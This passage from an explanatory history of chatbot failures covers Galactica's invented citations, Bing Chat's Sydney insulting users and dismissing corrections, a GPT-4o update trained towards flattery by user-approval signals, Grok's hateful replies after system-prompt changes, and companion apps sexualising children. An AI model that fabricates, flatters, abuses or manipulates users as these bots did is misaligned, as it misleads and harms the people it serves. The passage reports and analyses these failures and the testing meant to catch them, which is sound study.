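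The team had also tried identifying papers by codes of letters and digits. Titles led to more accurate predictions, but smaller models were more likely to invent them. Taylor and colleagues chose titles and noted the trade-off.

They then tested Galactica on 1,869 passages from real papers, each cut off just before a reference. The largest model predicted the right reference 36.6% of the time, while the best of three search programs did so 8.2% of the time. This was a real advance, but the comparison leaves out that Galactica could invent papers, while a search program returns only papers that exist. Many of Galactica's wrong answers were probably real papers, though, and some may have suited the passage as well as the one originally cited.

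A partial remedy seems to have been available. To run the search programs, the team had built an index of the titles and abstracts of all the references in the test. It could have used a similar index of the whole collection to check each title Galactica produced and flag those that were missing. This would have caught many of the made-up references, though it would have missed false sentences without citations and real papers cited for things they do not say, and it would sometimes have wrongly flagged a paper too new to be in the collection. The paper describes no such check, but it lists verification of the model's output as future work and calls it "critical for production applications".

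### Galactica's three days

Meta presented Galactica as a tool that people could use right away. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta claimed at launch that it could, among other things, summarize academic literature, solve mathematical problems and "generate Wiki articles". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it would turn a text prompt into a paper with "relevant references, formulas, and everything". The team was confident enough to use Galactica for parts of its own paper, including to recommend missing citations.

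The team's model card, a short document describing what a model is for and where it fails, was far more cautious. The copy on Hugging Face, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, lists researchers who study language models as the main intended users. It warns that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", especially on less popular scientific concepts, and that its output, including citations, may be untrue. It also advises against using the model in a finished product without safeguards. The paper reports that the largest version chose the true answer to 26% of the multiple-choice questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That was better than similar open models, but the team called the result low.

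A researcher who studies language models can work with one that makes up references, and may even find it interesting, but a student who wants a literature review cannot use it, because checking every reference and claim takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The public demo was open to both, and the launch claims suited the student's needs better than the researcher's.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November, its third day. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* reports that the company "paused" it after users obtained racist, dangerous and incorrect text. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) described the output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. The plausibility was a large part of the problem. BlenderBot's claim to be a plumber is obviously false, but a false scientific article with formulas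 and references looks much like a true one, and readers might come across it long after someone copied it from the demo.

LeCun blamed the users in a tweet reproduced by Stuff (2022), writing that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and adding "Happy?" MIT Technology Review, in an article excerpted by the blogger Hasnain, wrote that this was "not quite Meta's Tay moment" but showed "the same naivete". A critic quoted there said that big technology companies "keep doing this" and would not stop.

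LeCun's answer accounts for some of the bad output, but not for the invented references. Someone who asks a model for a racist article, or for an article on a ridiculous premise, is partly responsible for the result. But a user who asked for a paper with relevant references was doing what LeCun had suggested on launch day, and Meta had warned in the model card that the references might be wrong.

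The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a position between the two sides in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. He supported the researchers and found their work technically impressive, but he saw a risk of "large-scale fakery". He would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo, much as Dinan and colleagues had recommended.

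After Meta withdrew the demo, anyone with suitable hardware could still download Galactica and run it, as Snoswell and Burgess noted. Meta had removed only the easy way to try the model, which most non-specialists would have used.

### What passed from one team to the other

The Galactica team had learned some lessons from earlier chatbots. They tested the model for stereotypes and toxic language, and it did better than comparable models. On one test of stereotypes, where an unbiased model would score 50, Galactica scored 60.5 and OPT-175B, the model behind BlenderBot 3, scored 69.5. These tests covered roughly the kind of harm that had led to Tay's shutdown, but they could not show how people would react to a false encyclopedia article.

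Meta seems not to have repeated BlenderBot 3's testing with people when it built Galactica. BlenderBot 3's developers had paid people to talk to the bot, studied trolls and run a public trial. The Galactica paper relies mainly on automatic tests with known answers, and describes no trial in which outsiders used the model for their own work or tried to make it fail. A few dozen scientists asking Galactica about their own specialities would probably have found invented references within an afternoon.

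Both teams published warnings, so a lack of warnings can't explain why only one demo survived. Meta's promises about each demo matter more. Meta introduced BlenderBot 3 as an experiment that would make mistakes and asked the public to help correct them. It introduced Galactica as a new way to use scientific knowledge, so every false statement was a failure at its intended job. The audiences also differed. Few people went to BlenderBot 3 for reliable information about American politics, whereas Galactica attracted scientists, who could recognize mistakes in their own fields and had good reason to be angry about fake papers.

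The two teams also differed on who could have the model itself. BlenderBot 3's developers expected the potential for misuse to grow with model size, so they made the smaller versions openly available but required researchers to apply for the largest. The Galactica team released all its versions under a non-commercial licence.

There is no sign that the Galactica team used the 2021 paper on safety. Taylor and colleagues cite another paper by Dinan, about a chatbot that draws on Wikipedia, but not that one. Some of them may still have read it, and they may have thought it did not apply because its title refers to conversational AI and they were building a tool for science. Its discussion of three effects contains little about invented references, but its general advice on audience, trials and outside views did apply to Galactica.

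The teams did have some contact. Taylor and colleagues thank Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal, two of BlenderBot 3's developers, for help with the software used to train Galactica, and they thank Pineau for her "leadership support". Pineau had publicly defended BlenderBot 3 three months earlier, so at least one senior person connected with Galactica knew how the public had received Meta's previous demo. The paper doesn't mention any advice from the BlenderBot 3 team about releasing a demo.

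Staff turnover is a poor explanation for Galactica. Important people could have left in the three months between the launches, but a different team worked on Galactica, so it had no experience of launching BlenderBot 3 to lose. Forgetting is also a weak explanation, since Meta's announcement, its flagging figures and the 2021 paper were all public and recent. More likely, the knowledge stayed with the people who worked on chatbots, or the Galactica team knew the risk and misjudged how people would respond. The statements about hallucination in Galactica's paper and model card support the second possibility.

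Meta may also have learned the wrong lesson from BlenderBot 3. It had released an imperfect model with warnings, received some bad press, and kept the demo running. Someone planning Galactica's launch that autumn could reasonably have concluded that the public would tolerate mistakes if the company admitted them in advance. No document shows that anybody at Meta reasoned this way, but after BlenderBot 3 they had little reason to expect to withdraw Galactica within three days.

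### The case for open demos

Pineau's argument for public demos is stronger than the screenshots suggest. Shuster and colleagues pointed out that paid testers follow instructions, so their conversations may not reflect what ordinary users want to talk about. Jabberwacky's log had suggested much the same. Meta's demo gave the company examples of real trolls, and the developers found that their methods for spotting trolls also worked better on this data when they considered each user's whole record. They promised to share the conversations with other researchers, who usually can't get such data because companies keep it private.

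Releasing a model openly also exposes it to scrutiny that the company does not control. A reporter found BlenderBot 3's election denial within days, and scientists exposed Galactica's fabrications almost as quickly. If Meta had kept both models private, outsiders would have known less about their faults, and other companies could have learned less from them.

As with Tay, though, these benefits did not require opening the demo to everyone on the first day. Meta could have started by giving Galactica to scientists from twenty fields and published the mistakes they found along with the model. The case for openness is also stronger for BlenderBot 3, whose developers had explained how they would collect and use feedback from users. The Galactica paper describes no comparable plan for its demo. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI released ChatGPT just two weeks after Galactica, and the public received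 that demo very differently.

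## Bing Chat and the complaints from its early tests, 2020–2023

On 23 November 2022, eight days after Meta released Galactica, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney, a chatbot that had turned abusive while Microsoft was testing it in its search engine, Bing. Eleven weeks later, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot, usually called Bing Chat, which soon abused reporters and early users in much the same way. Because Gupta's thread was public, one can trace how far her warning got inside Microsoft.

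### One thread on a support forum

Gupta titled the thread "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The trouble began when Gupta compared Sydney unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When Gupta then threatened to report its rudeness, Sydney called this "a useless action" and told Gupta "No one will listen to you or believe you" and "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". It also said "I do not learn or change from your feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

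Gupta provoked the bot only mildly at first, by saying he preferred another robot, but he swore at it as the argument went on, so a reader at Microsoft could have blamed the exchange on a user looking for trouble. In a later exchange, the user was right. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an argument on 5 December about who owned Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran it and accused the user of spreading disinformation. When the user cited a tweet by Musk as evidence, the bot dismissed it as a hoax, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Language models often give out-of-date facts, but it is a more serious fault for a search engine to attack people who correct them.

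A second user, who had access to the bot from mid-December to early January, reported a string of replies like "You are wrong, and I am right", ending with "You are human, and I am bot." Semafor quotes a user who wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

Nobody outside Microsoft could confirm that these transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange. They are probably genuine, because a hoaxer would have had to invent in November the tone that made Bing Chat notorious in February, then post the transcripts on Microsoft's own site under a code name few outsiders knew.

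A support agent replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" It was, but there is no sign that her question led to any action. Sydney was an internal code name and Gupta had misspelled it, so an agent who looked it up might well have found nothing.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic, a company that maps large collections of information, drew attention to the thread on 20 February 2023, when Bing Chat was already in the news. That month Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He insisted that Microsoft had received no complaints of this kind at all, but afterwards conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few.

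The bot had told Gupta that nobody would listen, and for three months that was more or less true.

### The launch and the limit on conversations

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it first to a limited group. According to an article on techyes, users found within days that it could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. The bot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page.

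On 21 February Jordi Ribas, a vice president responsible for search and AI, gave Microsoft's explanation. He wrote that very long chat sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to less accurate answers or an unintended tone.

One likely reason is that, in a chat, such a model continues a text made up of the maker's instructions followed by the conversation so far. If the instructions run to 600 words and each exchange adds 150, the instructions make up 44% of the text after five exchanges and 7% after fifty. If most of the rest is a quarrel, the model is likely to continue it.

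Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns. It soon loosened this to six turns and 60 chats a day, according to a second techyes article. When a user asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. On 22 February, less than a week after these fixes, Microsoft announced it was bringing the chatbot to phones, according to Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

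The five-turn limit prevented long quarrels but didn't make the model any better at handling them. Microsoft then needed months of work before people could again have a long conversation with Bing. Still, the company could have launched with a cap, since one is easy to add and Microsoft had it running within about two weeks of the announcement.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reports that Microsoft also described chatting for "social entertainment" as a new use it had found for the product. People had mostly used Microsoft's XiaoIce and SmarterChild, whose maker Microsoft had bought, for the same purpose, though it may have been new for a search engine. A team that remembered either bot would have tested long, aimless conversations before launch. Microsoft's developers may have done so, but the limit they chose afterwards suggests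 they had planned mainly for people with a question.

Executives defended the launch as a way to learn. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, told Axios that a company has to get a product out and "test it with people", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

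Scott was right that people behave differently with a public bot than in a laboratory. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney with people in India, and Gupta had found the problem. That trial could have been the first step of a staged release if somebody had checked the results. By Scott's reasoning, Microsoft should have been looking at the forum.

### What Microsoft had in place

Microsoft had more formal safeguards in 2023 than when it launched Tay. In 2022 its Office of Responsible AI published a 27-page standard on how to apply the company's principles to its products. The standard requires teams to write an impact assessment identifying the harms a system could do. Since 2018, a specialist team at Microsoft had also been testing the company's AI systems by attacking them.

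Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote around the time of the launch that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms, built ways to measure them, and worked to reduce them. Microsoft (2023) gave more detail that autumn in an account of its safety policies for the British government. Its staff had first red-teamed the underlying model with OpenAI. Experts then attacked Bing Chat itself in numerous rounds, while other testers used it as ordinary users would to see what might go wrong. The company measured how often the bot produced harmful or unsupported content and how often people got around its rules, and it used classifiers to block some replies.

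So Microsoft had corrected the omission suggested by Peter Lee's post on Tay, that too few people had tried to make the bot misbehave. It is unclear why so much testing did not prevent the February conversations. The testers may have kept their sessions short, or found the problem and thought it rare. In its account for the British government, Microsoft lists the limit on exchanges among its precautions against "conversational drift", but does not mention that it imposed the limit only after users had encountered the drift. Its description of the launch also does not mention the earlier trials in India, or any step for collecting complaints from a trial before releasing the product more widely.

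The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft against moving too quickly with a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4, because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time. Microsoft went ahead with the launch. A version of the report carried by Lokmat Times said that only a few teams at Microsoft could examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models, so most of the company had little basis of its own for judging such a warning.

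The two companies also had a joint body to decide such matters, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021. When a new model crosses certain capability thresholds, the board is supposed to review it before its first release or use in a product. Staff record the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. Microsoft then separately reviews the finished product. Microsoft told the British government that the board's process had covered GPT-4.

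### The alleged test of GPT-4 in India

Several former OpenAI insiders say Microsoft bypassed this board in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, made the allegation in a June 2024 New York Times article, which NZ Herald reprinted. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

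Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered the article's wider criticism by saying the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The allegation came up again in a 2025 book about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), Hagey describes the Indian test as the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's control and says the company's independent directors learned of it informally. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman had not told them.

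Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the fullest version in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. As the director Tasha McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft has reversed its denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

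Although there are several of these accounts, they are not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed the same open letter criticizing OpenAI in 2024, and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence, because the company had good reason to stand by its denial. But Microsoft confirmed only which model it had tested. The claim that it lacked the board's approval still rests on the former insiders and on documents the reporters saw.

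The trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft began in April 2026, and in May witnesses discussed OpenAI's safety record again. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk accuses the defendants of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers, said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that she left in 2024 as it dissolved her team. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. Other testimony that week described products launched without proper safety reviews or without the board's knowledge, according to Sarkari Forms. Piedmont Exedra doesn't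 report either woman saying anything about India, so its account of their testimony concerns OpenAI's general approach to safety and adds little about this test.

### Three events in the same country

There were three separate events in India, and the evidence for each is different. Many retellings merge them into one story, in which Microsoft secretly tested GPT-4 there, heard that it was abusive, and launched it anyway.

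| Event | When | Model | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of Sydney in India and a few other countries | From late 2020 | "Earlier models" | Confirmed |
| Complaints on the support forum | From 23 November 2022 | Unknown | Confirmed that Sydney preceded the new Bing; no comment on Gupta's exchange |
| Test of GPT-4 on Bing in India | 2022 | An early version of GPT-4 | Denied in 2024, since reportedly confirmed |

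The code name Sydney links the trials to the complaints. Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokeswoman, said Sydney was an old name for a chat feature that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that what it learned from the tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing.

It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022, so the timing allows it, and the bot's tone in November closely matched that of Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. But Roulston mentioned only earlier models. The argument about Twitter doesn't help identify the model, since any model trained before Musk bought the company would have made the same mistake. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, treats the GPT-4 test and Sydney as the same thing, which is plausible but goes further than anything Microsoft has confirmed.

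It is also unknown whether Gupta's thread was among the reports of strange behaviour that, in Kokotajlo's account, reached the Deployment Safety Board. Kokotajlo did not say who wrote them, and they could have come from the forum, other users or Microsoft's staff.

### Where the warning stopped

Information about the chatbot's behaviour was on Microsoft's website, and a support agent had read it, but the executive who ran the product appears not to have heard of it. Windows Central concluded that Microsoft was either ignorant of the behaviour or negligent in releasing the chatbot. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked, in disbelief, whether the company had known in November and "powered through". Both treated Microsoft as if it were one person who either knew or did not.

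Parakhin probably never knew about the thread. If he had read it and decided to ignore it, he would hardly have announced that there was no such feedback, when anyone with a search engine could prove him wrong. He is also unlikely to have forgotten it, since the complaint was only 76 days old at the launch.

More likely, the complaint had no way of reaching anyone who could act on it. Parakhin's admission implies that his team did analyse feedback from the trials, but either that feedback didn't include the forum or the analysis filtered these posts out. Apparently nobody had told the agent which products were in testing or whom to alert about them. Decades earlier, Barry Turner had found that neglecting outside complaints was a common cause of disasters. Microsoft could easily have remedied this kind of neglect by giving its support staff a list of current trials with a contact for each,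 and by requiring somebody to read the complaints before the launch.

Microsoft knew that chatbots tend to behave erratically. Its red-teaming was a response to that tendency, and OpenAI had reportedly warned it about strange answers. Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for overlooking such a well-known problem. That standard is fair, but Microsoft seems to have gone ahead despite knowing about the problem, hoping to overtake Google.

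OpenAI's warning was general, and the obvious way to heed it was to wait, which Microsoft did not want to do. Gupta's was more specific. It showed the bot becoming hostile to a user during an argument, and a developer who read it could have tried the same thing and proposed a limit on turns before Christmas. Microsoft could have adopted that limit without delaying the launch. The decision to go ahead therefore explains why Bing Chat came out in February, and the lack of a route for reports from the forum helps explain why it came out without the limit. If Kokotajlo is right, however, reports much like Gupta's did reach the Deployment Safety Board, so a better route from the forum might have changed very little.

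## Chatbot failures from 2023 to 2026, and which older ones became rarer

Deepa Gupta's complaint about Bing Chat probably never reached anyone who could act on it. OpenAI, which had supplied Bing Chat's model, had its own failure two years later, after its testers had warned the people who decided on the launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it gave ChatGPT users an update of GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, that flattered them and told them what they wanted to hear. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

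### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines *sycophancy* as an AI model "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that, as well as flattering users, its GPT‑4o update had fed their anger and doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Dinan and colleagues had described much the same fault in 2021 as the Yea-sayer effect, so the failure counts as a recurrence. By the time of the update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

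OpenAI trains such an update in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then writes its own answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

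An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a blunt answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the total, the blunt answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.4, and training then pushes the model towards flattery even though no one asked for it.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of users and given it fresher data. Staff test many such adjustments separately and then combine them, and each of these changes had looked like an improvement by itself.

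Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, so an update that it expected to be "fairly subtle" may not have qualified.

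None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the company's researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. Meta had a similar gap in 2022 between the people who studied how chatbots fail and the people who launched Galactica.

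The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

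The A/B test was a staged release, the safeguard that might have spared Microsoft and Meta several weeks of trouble. It failed because the check between stages, like the training, relied on whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial with ten times as many users would have had the same flaw and made OpenAI more confident in the result.

OpenAI reacted fairly quickly after the release. It watched early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

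OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. Until then it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

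The software developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second is much more useful than Peter Lee's post on Tay, because an engineer at another company could learn from it which test was missing, which training signal to distrust, and how the wrong decision came about. But OpenAI did not say how many testers had objected or who overruled them, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the company has since blocked a launch because testers felt something was off.

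### Grok's repeated failures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X, formerly Twitter. Anyone can tag it and everyone can read its replies. The same conditions made Tay a tempting target.

In February 2025, users discovered a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wrote that the employee had made the change believing it would help.

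On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and said someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A day later Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

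Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made insinuations about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized that Friday and gave an explanation that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI's staff identified these lines by experimenting with the instructions, and concluded that the lines had led Grok to put engaging users above its values and to reinforce hatred already present in a thread.

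The Grok episode resembles Tay's in the kind of harm, the platform and the duration, since the update was live for 16 hours. Grok read the surrounding posts whenever it wrote a reply, so a hateful thread and an instruction to match its tone were enough to produce hateful replies. Unlike with Tay, nobody had to teach it anything or find a command that made it repeat text.

xAI had kept at least part of its promise to publish the prompts. Over the 4 July weekend, outsiders could read a new line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed, although Czopek's experts thought Grok's instructions had probably contributed. If the update of 7 July added old instructions behind the scenes, the published prompt was also incomplete, and anyone who checked it would have missed the lines that xAI considered decisive.

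The monitoring xAI had promised doesn't seem to have helped much either. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own figures the update ran until about 3 p.m. A team allowed to switch Grok off without further approval would presumably have been faster.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for failures in February, May and July of the same year. So is turnover, at least between the first two, since Babuschkin answered for xAI both times. The February excuse does point to a related problem, which is that a newcomer could change a public bot's instructions before learning how the company worked. xAI also had a remedy, since it deleted the offending lines. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. This sensitivity may be hard to remove, but a company can test every change of instructions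 on a few hundred hateful threads before releasing it.

xAI's weak control over changes therefore explains a good deal. In each episode, a change to the instructions reached the public before anyone had caught the problem. The company had found the general lesson in May, when it promised better reviews, but the July change came through the code that assembled the instructions, which a review of the prompt itself might not cover.

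Incentives probably explain much of the rest. Musk wanted a bot that was less "woke" than its rivals, and a company that tells its bot to offend some people has less room for error than one that wants it to be polite. xAI also released its next model, Grok 4, as planned on 9 July, the day after Grok praised Hitler and two days before the apology. The Decoder doubts that the earlier changes were accidents. In tests in April, Grok was still softening its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. If somebody at xAI wanted those answers, the company had bad publicity to deal with but no failure to learn from.

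On 29 December 2025, a Grok image-generation feature became available on X, and people used it to undress and sexualise photographs of women and children. The campaign group CCDH estimated that it had produced about three million sexualised images by 8 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. That is about 190 a minute. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom was still giving updates on the case in October.

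X's first public response put the responsibility on users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). Microsoft had earlier blamed users for Santa's replies, and Coca-Cola had blamed Gawker. Lee Luda's users had also traded ways to sexualise a bot, but Luda was fictional, whereas Grok's pictures showed real people. A tester could have typed the obvious request before launch, and X announced its measures 17 days after the feature appeared, so the failure was evidently fixable.

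Governments had been complaining about Grok's images for ten months when a similar problem emerged at Meta. In November 2026, the news site 404 Media found that Meta's Muse chatbot had produced explicit role-play and images resembling real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026).

### Talkie and the children it was not meant for

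Talkie was removed from the App Store that month. Boyfriend Maker, another app for chatting with imaginary partners, had disappeared from the same store in 2012 over sexual replies. Talkie's characters included Santa, the role Microsoft's bot was playing when it talked about oral sex in 2007.

On New Year's Eve 2024, a mother identified as Steph found that her 12-year-old daughter had asked a Talkie character called Max for the worst words it could say. It called her worthless. When she said it had made her cry, it apologized, told her she was beautiful and said she belonged to it. Another mother learned that her 13-year-old was doing sexual role-play every day, and contacted about 20 therapists looking for one who understood emotional dependence on AI. Both accounts come from 凤凰网's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), a Chinese article on an investigation by ABC News in Australia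 and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain.

Talkie's rules already prohibited humiliating minors and producing explicit sexual content. Both major app stores rated the app 18+, but Talkie set the minimum age at 14 or 16, depending on the country, and let users state their own age (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). According to an Ofcom survey, about 3% of British children aged 8 to 14 visited Talkie in a single month.

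The technical cause is the flexibility of such an app. Any user can create a character and write instructions for how it should behave, and other people can then talk to it. A language model plays whatever role it is given, so MiniMax, the maker, cannot read every line in advance as Microsoft could have read Santa's script. But the app was also designed to suggest replies for users to send, and these steered them towards flirtatious or emotional conversations, according to Herald Sun's *Inside the ‘AI playground’*.

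MiniMax had a strong reason to keep people talking, because Talkie and Xingye, its Chinese version, brought in over 60% of the company's income in 2024. Users spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the two apps, according to company documents cited in Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Rudolf Fancsiki, who owns a smaller role-play app, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that a company interested only in money drops its guardrails, but that stronger age checks would drive users away. He and his wife personally read the content that their app flags.

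In July 2026 China banned intimate relationships between minors and the characters of companion apps, and the crackdown covered MiniMax's app Xingye. By then at the latest, MiniMax had an official list of what was wrong with such an app and a legal duty to fix it in China. Yet its app Talkie was still available to children abroad in November. The two apps may have differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that MiniMax's legal obligations mattered more than its know-how.

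Apple could have known earlier as well. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had a page about Talkie's risks by May 2026, and the Herald Sun had reported that a character encouraged a 13-year-old to "shower" with it. Apple removed the app only after the reporters asked it for comment. MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

Toys have since brought the problem to even younger children. In November, Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers gave sexualised answers. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

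### Confident falsehoods, and whether anyone could have fixed them

In October 2023, New York City opened a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI services, that made up answers, the same fault that ended Galactica's demo. Colin Lecher of The Markup found in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Like Galactica, the bot could produce a plausible answer without checking whether it was correct. The city had warned on the page that some answers might be wrong, and the mayor, Eric Adams, defended the bot as a pilot that would improve with use. Business owners who follow bad legal advice can be fined, but the city kept the bot online, much as Meta had kept BlenderBot 3.

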